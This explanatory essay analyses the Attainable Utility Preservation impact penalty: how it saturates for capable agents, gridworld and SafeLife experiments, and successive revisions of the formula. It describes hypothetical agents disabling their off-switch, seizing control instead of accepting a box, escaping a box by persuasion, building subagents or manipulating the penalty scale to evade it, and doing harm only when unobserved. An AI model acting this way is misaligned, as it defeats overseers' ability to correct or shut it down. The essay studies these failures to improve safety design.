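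Turner meant his other case to be more informative. He imagined an agent with a solar system's worth of computronium, a hypothetical material that computes as efficiently as possible. It is enormously capable but not all-powerful, so making a paperclip still takes some effort. Turner argued that because the agent keeps recalculating the impact unit, its scaled penalties should stay roughly the same, and so should its impact budget. It might make several times as many paperclips, but only by using the budget more efficiently.

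He gave no figures for this case, so the ones here are invented to show what the argument depends on. Suppose that making a paperclip initially changes attainable utility by one millionth, while razing a city changes it by one thousandth, which is 1,000 times as much. With a budget of N = 10, the scaled penalty for razing the city is 100, so the agent will not do it.

Now suppose the agent becomes far more capable and both changes shrink by a factor of a thousand, to one billionth and one millionth. The ratio is still 1,000 and the scaled penalty is still 100, because dividing by the impact unit cancels out the effect of saturation. But if both changes instead shrink to one billionth, the ratio is 1 and the scaled penalty for razing the city is 0.1, the same as for making a paperclip. The agent will then raze the city if this improves its score on the main goal by more than 0.1.

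Turner's argument therefore requires the two losses in attainable utility to shrink roughly in proportion, which might happen if attainable utility depends mainly on resources. If an agent had a thousand times more energy, using some of it to make a paperclip or to raze and rebuild a city would reduce its attainable utility less, and both losses would shrink by the same proportion. This can be true even when the agent is close to the upper limit on every goal, because extra energy then adds almost nothing to its attainable utility.

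The proportion no longer holds if every action also carries a small fixed penalty. Such a penalty can come from the time step the action takes up, or from goals that score the agent's own actions, since any action lowers the score on a goal that rewards doing nothing. Turner expected such goals to penalize all actions about equally, and he thought that dividing by the impact unit would smooth this out. But once the fixed penalty is much larger than the penalty for using resources, dividing gives nearly the same result for every action.

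Suppose the fixed loss is one billionth of attainable utility. The energy used for a paperclip initially adds a loss of one millionth, and the energy used for the city adds a thousand times as much. Both energy losses are inversely proportional to the agent's energy supply. The losses in this table are in billionths, and N is again 10.

| Energy supply | Cost of a paperclip | Cost of razing the city | Ratio | Scaled penalty for the city |
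|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1,001 | 1,000,001 | 999 | 100 |
| 1,000 times larger | 2 | 1,001 | 500 | 50 |
| 1 million times larger | 1.001 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 1 billion times larger | 1.000001 | 1.001 | 1 | 0.1 |

The scaled penalty drops below 1 when the supply is about 110,000 times its initial size. A designer who chose N by watching the agent at the two smaller sizes would have seen the penalty easily stop it from razing the city in both cases.

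If an all-powerful agent measured its impact unit immediately after making the paperclip, goals that reward inaction would also make the unit nonzero. Turner's fallback would still apply, because it activates if either the immediate or the long-term unit is 0. The long-term unit can be 0 because, after several steps of waiting, the action may no longer affect how well the agent can achieve its goals.

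Even without a fixed cost, some harms would take little energy. Opening the gates of a dam above a city might take no more than making a paperclip. A weak agent would still receive a large penalty if it depended on the city for electricity or spare parts. An agent with a solar system at its disposal can get these elsewhere, so it loses little more than the energy used to open the gates, and the ratio is again close to 1.

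People might respond to the flood by switching the agent off, and Turner gave considerable weight to this possibility. Shutdown reduces every attainable utility to 0, so an AUP agent has to be very careful not to change the probability of being shut down. Turner called this an approval incentive, and noted that the agent would do small bad things only if it was practically sure that nobody would find out. The incentive can be extremely strong when the impact unit is small. If the unit is one billionth, N is 10 and all attainable utilities are close to 1, then changing the probability of shutdown by more than one in a hundred million rules out an action.

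Almost anything the agent does might change the probability by that much, including things people would like it to do. Shah also raised this problem, arguing that if people are used to the reference action, but every other action makes them slightly more likely to switch the agent off, the agent can do nothing else. Turner conceded that this might be too restrictive. He calculated the impact unit from the immediate penalty, which leaves out people's later reactions, so the unit does not grow to compensate. But if the agent is so powerful that nobody could switch it off, the approval incentive disappears.

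The 2018 formula therefore paralyzes the agent at the exact limit of total control. Just below that limit, it might permit the destruction of a city or forbid nearly everything. The change can be abrupt. If the impact unit is exactly 0, every action has a penalty of 1.01, but if every action has the same tiny measured impact, the penalty is 1/N, or 0.1 in these examples.

A designer could activate the fallback at some small positive value instead of at 0. But the unit can be small for other reasons, so the designer would need to know which values indicate danger. Turner noted that extending the planning period without limit would probably send the long-term unit to 0 in the real world, even for an agent without extraordinary powers. In their 2019 paper, Turner and colleagues still let designers divide by the penalty of a mild action instead of by total attainable utility.

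## Experiments with weak agents in gridworlds and SafeLife

Researchers have tested AUP in two main studies, both with simulated agents much weaker than those in Turner's thought experiments. The first, *Conservative Agency*, used five tiny grid levels. The agent can move in four directions or do nothing, and an episode lasts at most 20 steps. In four levels, it earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode. In the fifth, called Offset, it earns 1 for pushing a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase hits the wall and disappears.

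Turner and colleagues also kept a score that the agent never saw. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 2 for causing the side effect that the level tested for. An agent that did both therefore scored −1, which is worse than the 0 it would have scored by standing still.

Each trial used a fresh random draw of 30 auxiliary goals. The agent explored at random for 4,000 episodes and then spent 2,000 more mostly following its best policy so far. The discount factor γ was 0.996, the penalty weight λ was 0.67, and the learning agent's performance is an average over 50 trials.

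The experiments tested two main versions of AUP. One learned by trial and error and compared each action with a single step of inaction. The other planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the level, and calculated the penalty by simulating the action followed by waiting until the ninth step. The experiments also included an ordinary learning agent with no penalty.

| Level | Side effect | Ordinary agent | One-step AUP | Nine-step AUP |
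|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Wedging a crate in a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Damage | Bumping into a pacing person, who disappears | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Correction | Disabling the off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Offset | Putting the rescued vase back on the belt | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

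Changing any one of the main design choices made the nine-step agent fail at least one level. It failed Correction when it counted only losses in attainable utility, and Offset when it compared its actions with a world in which it had never acted. When it compared them with the starting state, it failed both Correction and Interference.

The one-step agent failed Correction because its comparison ended before the level would have switched it off. It left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at that setting it never reached the goal square in any level. In *Attainable Utility Preservation*, a forum post about both studies, Turner described another solution, which was to compare waiting five steps with disabling the switch and then waiting four. This version passed Correction and did as well as before in the other levels. Saturation did not contribute to the failure, since shutdown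 would have reduced all the agent's attainable utilities to zero.

### Fewer goals and more patience

Turner and colleagues also varied the number of auxiliary goals and found that five were enough to discourage side effects. They reasoned that if the attainable utilities for different goals were unrelated, a designer would have to draw an enormous number of random goals to find one that did this. Their result suggests that the damage in these levels affects many goals at once.

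The best value of γ for Options was about 0.996. At low values, an agent's attainable utility depends so heavily on its immediate surroundings that every move incurs a large penalty. Performance also fell as γ approached 1, but saturation doesn't seem to be the cause. A patient agent loses almost nothing from damage it can repair, whereas the agent in Options can't get the crate out of the corner, so in theory the loss remains however patient it is.

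*Conservative Agency* attributes this to the auxiliary utilities becoming harder to learn. The agent used Q-learning, which starts with rough estimates of each action's value and corrects them with experience. In the worst case, each full round of corrections multiplies the remaining error by γ. Removing 99% of an error can take about 460 rounds at γ = 0.99, 1,150 at 0.996 and 46,000 at 0.9999. With the same amount of training, a more patient agent may therefore have a less accurate penalty.

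### Dividing by total attainable utility

In these experiments the penalty scale was the agent's total attainable utility under inaction. The scaled penalty for an action a in a state s was

Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Dividing by the scale cancels the units of the rewards, but the scale also grows with the agent's abilities, so a more capable agent receives a smaller penalty for the same loss.

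This effect is fairly small. Suppose there is one auxiliary goal, measured from 0 to 1, and breaking a machine always reduces attainable utility by 0.05. If the agent could otherwise attain 0.5, the scaled penalty is 0.05/0.5, or 0.10. If it could attain 0.99, the penalty is 0.05/0.99, or about 0.05, so an almost perfect agent still incurs about half the penalty of a mediocre one.

But a more capable agent will probably lose less than 0.05, because it can repair or replace the machine. If it loses only 0.0005, the scaled penalty is also about 0.0005, nearly 200 times smaller than the mediocre agent's. The smaller loss accounts for a factor of 100 and the larger scale for a factor of about 2, so removing the scale would undo only the factor of 2.

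Total attainable utility also depends on an arbitrary choice of zero for the reward. If the agent runs indefinitely, adding a constant b to the reward at every step does not change the best policy for the goal. Turner and colleagues note in an appendix that it raises every attainable utility by b/(1 − γ). This increase cancels out of the difference between acting and waiting, but it stays in the scale.

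For example, suppose γ is 0.996 and the agent could attain 100 out of a possible 250 for some goal. An action that lowers the attainable value by 10 has a scaled penalty of 0.10. If the designer adds 9 to every reward, the agent could attain 2,350 out of a possible 2,500. The action still lowers this value by 10, so the scaled penalty is now 0.004. The agent also appears close to saturation, at 94% of the maximum, although neither the agent nor the damage has changed. Dividing by the penalty for a mild action avoids this problem because the constant cancels out of that penalty too.

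### Why the agent stops finishing its task

Reaching the goal square ends the episode and leaves the agent with no attainable utility, so the scaled penalty is always 1, even if a designer adds a constant to the rewards.

The agent therefore earns 1 − λ for finishing. At λ = 0.67 this is 0.33, which is still better than earning nothing. When λ is above 1, the total is negative and the agent never finishes.

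Damage that the agent can repair has no such guaranteed penalty. At γ = 0.996, the scaled penalty for damage that takes one step to undo is at most 0.004. With λ = 0.67, this lowers the agent's reward by at most 0.0027. Reaching the goal four steps sooner is worth about 0.005, so the agent will do the damage if this saves it four steps.

A λ closer to 1 would penalize the damage more and make hurrying less valuable. But each extra step of a detour can incur as large a penalty as the damage, so the higher weight may also discourage the detour. Turner and colleagues suggested lowering λ gradually until the agent does something useful, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that is not cautious enough. For an agent that can quickly repair anything, the first useful setting might already permit a great deal of damage.

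### A larger world

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner and colleagues tested AUP on SafeLife, a benchmark that Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley presented in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid come to life or die according to how many of their neighbors are alive. A SafeLife agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy the cells next to it. It can also disturb a moving pattern just by approaching, because the cells immediately around it neither come to life nor die. A SafeLife level has billions of states, compared with dozens in the gridworld levels.

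The agent earns a reward for creating gray cells in marked areas in the "append" tasks, and for removing red cells in the "prune" task. The levels also contain green patterns that don't affect its reward. The benchmark measures side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with how they would have been if the agent had not interfered. Disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4 to the side effect score.

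A random reward for each state would be almost impossible to learn in a world of this size, so the researchers derived a reward from the agent's observations. They recorded what the agent saw as it moved at random for 100,000 steps, then trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input, to reduce each observation to a single number. That number was the only auxiliary reward, and the researchers did not design it to relate to green cells.

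A second network learned the attainable utility for this goal over a million steps. The AUP agent then trained for 3.9 million steps, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The researchers no longer divided the penalty by total attainable utility, so the size of the penalty depended on the units of the auxiliary reward.

They compared this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), without a penalty. In most cases they averaged the results over four sets of eight levels, with five training runs per set.

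| Task | AUP side effects, relative to PPO | AUP reward, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Append, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Prune | About 75% | About the same |
| Append, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Append, with yellow cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |

AUP reduced side effects in all four tasks, but by very different amounts. It took about 780 steps per episode in the append task with more green cells, compared with 472 for PPO. A simpler agent, penalized for every cell that differed from the starting state, caused fewer side effects than AUP in that task and in the prune task. However, it earned less reward in both, and when yellow cells appeared at random it usually earned none.

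The researchers did not fully understand why AUP worked. Using four or eight auxiliary goals gave poor results in SafeLife, although more goals had helped in the gridworlds. The AUP agent also learned some tasks faster than PPO, so they suspected that the penalty might be guiding it toward the reward, apart from preserving its abilities. In *Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner wrote that he knew of no theory that explained the results.

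Most of the tests ran on the training levels, and side effects tended to increase with the number of levels. The weight λ also had a fairly narrow useful range. The agent was more cautious with a final λ of 0.5 and stopped moving altogether at higher values, so dropping the scale had not removed the risk of paralysis.

### How far the agents were from saturation

Neither study reports attainable utility as a share of its maximum. This would be hard in SafeLife because the auxiliary reward had different units in each trial. But the levels themselves suggest that the agents were far from saturation.

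In Options the agent cannot free the crate, and in Damage nothing brings the person back. Neither agent could find many substitutes, because the levels have so few states. Correction has only about 19, according to Turner's post.

An agent in a small world can still have high attainable utility for random goals. Suppose the earlier world of 2,000 states had only 20, and the agent could still reach any of them in one step. Its average normalized attainable utility would be 20/21, or about 0.95. If it permanently lost access to half the states, the average would fall to 10/11, a relative loss of 4.5%, compared with 0.05% in the larger world.

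This difference is enough to change what the agent does. At λ = 0.67, the penalty for losing half the states is 0.03 in the small world and 0.0003 in the large one. Reaching the goal a step later lowers the agent's return by about 0.0013, because it receives only 0.33 for finishing. The agent would make a long detour to avoid the damage in the small world but would not take even one extra step in the large one. Random goals may therefore have succeeded in the gridworlds partly because the levels were small.

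SafeLife has far more states, but its agents had much shorter horizons. Their discount factor was 0.97, so rewards more than about 33 steps away counted for little. If rewards are never negative, damage that takes ten steps to repair can reduce attainable utility by up to 26%, compared with 3.9% at γ = 0.996. Turner also noted in his post that actions in SafeLife are often very hard for the agent to undo.

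Another reason SafeLife could not have revealed saturation is that the network that estimated attainable utility stopped learning after its first million steps, while the agent continued to train. If the agent had later become skilled enough to rebuild any pattern, the penalty would still have reflected the abilities learned in those first million steps.

The two studies are good evidence that AUP can restrain agents that cannot easily repair what they break. Turner's optimism in the post was about "infra-human" AI, meaning systems less capable than people. In a note added in 2021, he expected AUP to have more trouble with effects far from the agent, such as those on the other side of the world, because they may not change what the agent can achieve.

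### The missing test

The obvious next experiment is to keep the penalty fixed and make the agent more capable. No study published by late 2026 appears to have done this, though several include some of the necessary parts.

One of the two AUP agents in *Conservative Agency* was more capable because it could plan ahead with a perfect model. But Turner and colleagues gave it the auxiliary utilities that the other agent had learned, so its greater ability did not affect those utilities. The planner also calculated its penalty over more steps, which allowed it to pass the Correction level. When Turner later reran that level, he changed the penalty but not the agent.

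*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) returned to Options and Damage. They calculated the auxiliary utilities with an exact solver, which avoids the learning problem that had complicated the earlier results for γ. In their experiment, the agent acts for ten steps before the designer tells it the true goal. Its score is the reward it earns toward that goal during the ten steps, plus the most it could earn afterward. They varied the true goal but not the agent's abilities.

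Their theory does cover a case much like saturation. Before it learns the true goal, the agent should balance the reward it expects now against its average ability to achieve the possible goals later. They proved that if this ability is the same in every state, the agent should simply maximize expected reward until it learns the goal. In this model, the agent then has no reason to preserve options, because it will be equally able to do the right thing wherever it ends up. However, the proof assumes that the agent will receive the correction and obey it.

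In a more recent test, the danger of doing harm varied by season. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, had an agent cross a simulated grid inhabited by eight species, which were numerous in summer and sparse in winter. Each auxiliary goal was to avoid harming one of the species. They compared an AUP agent with a fixed λ of 0.2 to one whose λ rose after it did harm and fell after safe steps.

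In a 70-step summer run, the fixed agent did more harm than the adjustable one, with scores of 88 and 61. In winter the fixed agent did less harm, scoring 19 to the adjustable agent's 55, but it once stood still for 33 steps in a row and visited only about half as many squares. A weight that suits one level of danger can therefore be wrong for another, but both agents had the same abilities throughout.

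Overman and Bayati also proved that an adjustable penalty weight λ of at least B/κ prevents harm if every harmful action has a penalty of at least κ before weighting and the agent can gain at most B by departing from a safe default action. If B is 1 and saturation shrinks the smallest penalty for a harmful action from 0.05 to 0.0005, the λ that guarantees safety rises from 20 to 2,000. At that weight, the agent would also avoid any harmless action with a similar penalty unless the action was very rewarding.

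Their method finds a suitable weight by observing harm and responding to it, which they acknowledge works less well for extremely rare catastrophes. In their main experiments, weaker language models supervised a stronger one and kept its violations close to a chosen rate, but the penalty was based on the supervisors' scores, not attainable utilities.

Other researchers have varied agents' ability without an impact penalty. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes agents of different sizes trained on the same flawed reward. Larger models earned more of the flawed reward but less of the reward the designers wanted, and their behavior sometimes changed abruptly at a certain size. An AUP experiment could use the same design, although, according to the paper, a larger model is not always a more capable agent.

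Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested sixteen language models on office-style tasks, with and without everyday hazards such as a misleading email or a failed booking. They also recorded irreversible effects outside the task. With all the hazards present, the average success rate fell from 69.5% to 31.3%, and the strongest models lost the most percentage points. None of the models had an impact penalty, so the study doesn't test whether such a penalty would saturate.

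A small experiment could test saturation directly. A researcher could give the agent in Options the ability to pull crates and vary how many steps it needs to free one from the corner. The auxiliary goals, γ and λ would stay the same, but a solver would recalculate the attainable utilities for each version of the agent. At the settings used in 2019, the penalty for wedging the crate would be at most 0.026 for an agent that needs ten steps to free it, and at most 0.0027 for an agent that needs one. If the formula predicts the agent's behavior well, then as the number of steps falls, the agent should at some point stop going around the crate and push it into the corner.

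## A boxed superintelligence and the rescaled penalty

A reader of Turner's 2018 post described an agent that is almost certain it could seize control from humans, and so could achieve almost any goal. People will soon try to box the agent, confining it so that it can achieve much less. The reader asked whether AUP penalizes the agent more for seizing control or for letting people box it, and guessed that accepting the box would incur the larger penalty, because seizing control preserves the agent's abilities.

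Turner, who posts on the forum as TurnTrout, replied that seizing control would incur the larger penalty. AUP compares each action with doing nothing. If the agent goes into the box by default, accepting the box is the same as doing nothing, while avoiding the box incurs a heavy penalty.

Suppose the agent could attain 0.99 of an auxiliary goal while free and 0.30 in the box. Seizing control then changes its attainable utility by 0.69 compared with inaction, and accepting the box doesn't change it. As with the off-switch, though, the comparison has to run until people have closed the box.

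The answer also relies on the reader's premise that the box greatly reduces what the agent can achieve. Turner questioned this premise in February 2020, while adapting AUP for superhuman agents. He took the debate about AI boxing to show that confining a superintelligence would barely reduce its attainable utility, because it could still do nearly as well as possible from inside, for example by persuading somebody to let it out. He wondered whether anything short of shutdown would ever change such an agent's power significantly.

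If the agent in the example could attain 0.985 in the box instead of 0.30, seizing control would change its attainable utility by only 0.005. Accepting the box still incurs no penalty, so Turner's ordering holds, but the penalty for seizing control is 138 times smaller. The formula for repair time similarly implies that an agent that could get out of the box in k steps gains at most a fraction 1 − γᵏ of its free attainable utility by staying out. That fraction is 3.9% when γ = 0.996 and the box holds the agent for ten steps.

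Using many random auxiliary goals does not guarantee a larger penalty. *Attainable Utility Preservation* notes that the expected penalty over random goals is at least as large as the change in the agent's power. This lower bound is useful when an action changes the agent's power a lot, but it guarantees very little if even putting the agent in a box hardly changes its power.

Turner also thought that equal changes in attainable utility could represent very different changes in power. An agent might go from 0.5 to 0.9 by making itself more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably involve taking power away from people, because the agent would already have made the easy improvements. Yet the dangerous change is only 0.09, while the harmless one is 0.4. Dividing by total attainable utility, as in the gridworld experiments, widens the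 gap. The harmless change becomes 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, and the dangerous one becomes 0.09/0.9, or 0.1, so the penalty for the harmless change is eight times the penalty for the dangerous one.

### Five versions of the formula

Turner dealt with these problems by revising the formula in stages. Every version subtracts a penalty from R(s, a), the reward for the task. Equation 1 is the 2019 formula with a single auxiliary goal i, and its penalty is

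λ · |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Turner tried the formula with survival as the auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent is switched on and 0 otherwise. Survival seemed a good stand-in for power. Gathering resources, avoiding shutdown and taking over the world all help an agent survive, so the formula would penalize them all. Turner thought that if the formula compared the agent's prospects after a week instead of after one step, it would cover all the classic stories of AI catastrophe without any information about human values.

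But he also found a loophole. A superintelligence could build a machine that watches its behavior and, whenever the agent tries to survive, limits it to its original prospects of survival. The agent could then become vastly better at its real task while its attainable utility for survival stayed the same. The device that Turner imagined in 2018, which displays whatever observations a goal rewards, exploits the same weakness.

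*Equation 2* closes this loophole by using the task itself as the auxiliary goal, which makes it an own-reward penalty. Writing Q without a subscript for the task, the penalty is

λ · |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)| / Q(s, ∅)

Turner reasoned that an agent seeks power to do better at its own task, and it can't get better at the task without raising its attainable utility for it. Keeping that attainable utility low would therefore also limit what the agent could achieve. He considered the objection that the agent maximizes its reward R minus the penalty, not R alone. But subtracting a penalty can only lower the total, so an agent that can attain little of R can also attain little of the penalized reward.

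The own-reward penalty also ignores harm that doesn't affect the agent's task. Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, objected that an agent could escape the penalty by building a subagent that pursues the task and restricts the original agent, so that acting and doing nothing have the same value for the original agent.

*Equation 3* stops penalizing the agent for reward it earns immediately. The value Q(s, a) has two parts: the reward for the present step, and γ times the value of the situation that follows. Equation 2 therefore penalizes an agent for doing its job. Suppose the agent could attain 0.5 by waiting, and it can pick up an extra 0.01 now without affecting its future. Equation 2 gives a penalty of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02λ, which cancels the extra reward when λ is 0.5. Turner wanted to penalize only changes in what the agent could do afterward. Let F(a)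 be the expected optimal value of the situation after action a, and F(∅) the same after one step of inaction. The penalty becomes

λ · |F(a) − F(∅)| / Q(s, ∅)

and the extra 0.01 incurs none. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that this is safe only if the agent can do no serious harm by grabbing immediate reward.

*Equation 4* replaces the penalty scale. In the earlier versions the scale grows as the agent becomes more capable, which shrinks the penalty. Turner now divided by how much the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step:

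λ · |F(a) − F(∅)| / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

Here V(s) is the optimal value of the present situation, so V(s) − Q(s, ∅) is the value the agent loses by doing nothing. If this loss is zero, inaction is optimal, and Turner had the agent do nothing.

*Equation 5* penalizes only gains:

λ · max(F(a) − F(∅), 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

Penalizing losses made sense when the auxiliary goals stood for things the designer might want to protect, but an agent already has a reason not to make itself less able to do its own task. Turner also wanted the agent to be free to follow cautious plans, many of which reduce how much of the task it could achieve.

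With these changes, he thought it hardly mattered which action counted as inaction. Even a random action would do, provided that it did not systematically make the agent better at its task.

### Dividing by the cost of inaction

Suppose a highly capable agent has an optimal value V of 0.990, which would fall to 0.989 if it did nothing for a step. It is considering an action that would increase its future attainable utility by 0.0005 compared with inaction. Equation 3 divides this gain by 0.989, for a penalty of about 0.0005λ. Equations 4 and 5 instead divide it by the 0.001 reduction in V from inaction, for a penalty of 0.5λ, nearly a thousand times as much. If the action instead reduced attainable utility by 0.0005, the penalty would still be 0.5λ under equation 4 but zero under equation 5.

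Unlike total attainable utility, the new scale does not depend on an arbitrary choice of zero, because adding a constant to every reward raises V(s) and Q(s, ∅) by the same amount.

Equation 4 needed a further correction because it penalizes losses of attainable utility. Suppose the only reward left is a coin worth 1 point, which the agent can pick up now or later. If γ is 0.996, waiting one step reduces the coin's value to 0.996, so inaction loses 0.004. Picking up the coin leaves nothing to gain afterward, which reduces future attainable utility by 1. Equation 4 therefore gives a penalty of λ × 1/0.004, or 250λ, and with any λ above 0.004 the agent would leave the coin on the ground. Under equation 5 it can take the coin without penalty, which is what Turner meant when he said that the agent should be free to use up one-off opportunities.

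For gains, the new scale has almost the opposite effect, because it limits most penalties. Suppose neither an action nor inaction earns any immediate reward. If the action is the best one available, the value lost by inaction is exactly γ times the gain in future value, so scaling by it makes the penalty λ/γ. At γ = 0.996 this is 1.004λ, whatever the size of the gain. The penalty is at most this large for any other action that gives up no immediate reward.

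In the boxing example, suppose that seizing control is the agent's best action and that one more step of inaction would put it in the box. The rescaled penalty for seizing control would then be about λ, compared with about 0.005λ under equation 3, even though being boxed would have lowered the agent's attainable utility by only half a percentage point.

The rescaling also gives many ordinary actions the same penalty. If the agent's best action is to walk toward its workbench, it incurs a penalty of about λ. Turner's harmless change from 0.5 to 0.9 and his dangerous change from 0.9 to 0.99 also each incur about λ if the agent can make them in one step and has no better option. The penalty for the harmless change is no longer eight times as large as the penalty for the dangerous one, but the dangerous change still doesn't have the larger penalty, even though Turner believed it involved a greater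 increase in power.

Some power-seeking incurs a penalty above λ. An agent that gives up 0.010 of reward now to gain 0.011 later is better off by 0.001. If this is its best action, doing nothing would forgo that 0.001, and the penalty is about 11λ. Equation 5 therefore heavily penalizes investments that barely pay off, but an investment that returns a hundred times what the agent gave up incurs only slightly more than λ.

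A reader of the 2020 proposal worried that an agent could manipulate the scale. The scale is large whenever the agent has an exceptionally good action available, so lesser gains are penalized less. Suppose the agent arranges for one possible action to gain it 0.1. If it instead takes an action that gains 0.01, the penalty is only about 0.1λ, a fifth of the penalty in the earlier example for a gain twenty times as large. The reader suggested that an agent might give up its ability to colonize distant galaxies to take total control of the Milky Way with little penalty.

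Turner thought that limiting rewards to values between 0 and 1 might prevent this, provided that reasonable plans achieved at least about 20% of the maximum. He added that experiments could look for such behavior. He acknowledged that the denominator was the one change that did not follow directly from the idea behind AUP, and said he had looked for a scale that would make sense in many situations and be hard to exploit. He did not think equation 5 was ready for use in a real superintelligence.

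### The off-switch again

Turner tested equation 5 on Correction, the gridworld level in which the agent will be switched off unless it disables the switch within two steps. With the one-step version of equation 1, the agent had left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, because reaching the goal incurred the only substantial penalty.

Under equation 5, the agent disables the switch only when λ is at most 0.125. The designer can therefore use a penalty weight about eight times smaller to prevent the agent from resisting shutdown. Finishing the level no longer incurs a penalty, because it reduces what the agent can do afterward. The agent is now penalized for following the best route toward the goal.

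A one-step comparison can produce this result because of the new scale. Early on, when the agent could still disable the switch a step later, waiting only delays it, which lowers its attainable utility by about 0.4% at γ = 0.996. Dividing by the loss from inaction turns this small reduction into a penalty of λ/γ for each step along the best route. When the agent has only one chance left to disable the switch, it would lose all its attainable utility by waiting, but acting still incurs a penalty of λ/γ. At λ = 0.125, about eight such steps cancel the reward of 1 for finishing.

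This improvement has little to do with the off-switch itself. The agent incurs the same penalty for crossing an empty square as for disabling the switch, if both are on its best route. An agent with a longer walk to the goal would give up at a lower λ even in a level with no switch. Turner left open whether equation 5 would encourage suitably mild behavior in richer environments, and he suggested experiments to find out.

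### The same scale for auxiliary goals

Equation 5 penalizes power and does not protect a vase unrelated to the task. But a designer could keep the auxiliary goals, penalize losses as well as gains, and adopt only the new scale. Each change in attainable utility would then be measured relative to the utility that inaction would lose for that goal. Since this scale turned 0.0005λ into 0.5λ, it might also restore the penalty for damage that a capable agent can repair.

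Neither Turner nor his critics worked through this case. Suppose the agent could attain a value of V for some auxiliary goal, and that an idle step forfeits one step of reward but changes nothing else. After idling, the agent can still attain V, but one step later, so the value of idling is γV. Idling therefore reduces the attainable value by V − γV, or (1 − γ)V.

Now suppose the agent destroys something that the goal requires and needs k steps to restore it. Its future value drops to γᵏV, whereas after an idle step it would have been V. The loss is (1 − γᵏ)V, and the scaled loss is

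(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

This is roughly k when the repair is short compared with the agent's horizon. The agent's attainable utility V cancels out, so the penalty no longer depends on how much of the goal the agent could achieve. As the agent becomes more patient and γ approaches 1, the relative loss from a ten-step repair approaches 0, but the rescaled loss approaches 10.

The scaled loss then measures only repair time. If an agent could rebuild a city in one step, destroying the city would have a scaled loss of 1, the same as the scaled loss from one idle step. Destroying a vase that took ten steps to replace would have a scaled loss of 9.8 at γ = 0.996, nearly ten times the loss for the city.

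For goals of this kind, the new scale has the same effect as a larger λ. Dividing by total attainable utility gives a scaled loss of 0.004 for a one-step repair, 0.039 for a ten-step repair and 1 for a permanent loss. Dividing by the cost of inaction instead gives 1, 9.8 and 250. These figures are 250 times larger, so keeping the old scale and multiplying λ by 250 would give the same penalties.

In the household robot example, γ is again 0.99, the straight route through the vase takes four steps, and the detour takes six. There are two auxiliary goals, and we assume that every step moves the robot one step closer to or farther from each goal. With the new scale, each step then incurs a penalty of about 2λ.

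At λ = 0.01, the detour is worth about 0.82 after the penalty. A robot that cannot replace the vase permanently loses one of its auxiliary goals by breaking it. The scaled loss is 100 and the penalty is about 1, which is more than the robot can earn, so it takes the detour. But if the robot can undo any move in one step, including breaking the vase, the straight route is worth about 0.88 and it goes through the vase. No other value of λ makes this robot take the detour, because the detour is longer and has more penalized steps, so raising λ reduces its value faster than that of the straight route.

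When the agent has many substitutes, the rescaled penalty can be small even for permanent destruction. In the world of 2,000 states described earlier, the agent can reach any state in one step, and breaking an irreplaceable vase puts half of the states out of reach for good. For an average random goal, the best remaining state gives about 0.0005 less reward per step than the best one before. Over a horizon of 250 steps, this adds up to about 0.12. Idling for one step in a typical state reduces reward by about 0.5, because the agent receives an average reward instead of one close to 1. Dividing the first loss by the second gives a scaled loss of about 0.25 for closing off half the world.

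The scale has a different problem with goals that inaction already satisfies. A designer who wants to protect the vase might include a goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step on which it is whole. As long as nothing else threatens the vase, doing nothing is the best way to pursue this goal. The denominator, which is how much the agent would lose by doing nothing, is then zero, so the scaled loss is undefined. Turner's rule for a zero denominator would stop the agent from doing anything. If the denominator is very small instead, perhaps because the agent could guard against an unlikely earthquake, even the smallest risk to the vase brings an enormous penalty.

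Adding up the losses from an action and the losses from inaction over all the goals, then dividing the first total by the second, would usually avoid a zero denominator. Suppose an idle step loses 1 unit for each of nine goals and nothing for a tenth, which rewards an intact vase. The total loss from inaction is 9. If the agent breaks the vase and needs one step to mend it, only the tenth goal loses value, by 1 unit, so the scaled loss is 1/9, or 0.11. A step in the wrong direction that sets the other nine goals back by 1 unit each has a scaled loss of 9/9, or 1, so the penalty for that step is nine times larger than the penalty for breaking the vase.

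### Setting the penalty weight

For equation 5, Turner again proposed lowering λ gradually from a high value until the agent does something useful. This rule is safe if every catastrophic plan has a much larger penalty than any plan the designer would want. Turner suggested that it should be at least ten times as large.

Turner derived this from a model in which an agent chooses among finitely many plans. Each plan has an impact and a score between 0 and 1, and the agent picks the plan for which the score minus λ times the impact is highest. Suppose that every catastrophic plan has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan, and that the best and worst reasonable plans differ in score by at least 0.3. He proved that, as λ falls, the agent then cannot choose a catastrophic plan until λ reaches a third of the value by which the agent is certain to have chosen a reasonable one.

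The proof does not establish how far the designer can safely lower λ at each step, and a large enough reduction could still skip the safe range. Turner suggested treating the inverse of λ as an impact budget, which the designer could increase by the impact of one paperclip at a time. He acknowledged that any estimate of the factor of ten would be informal.

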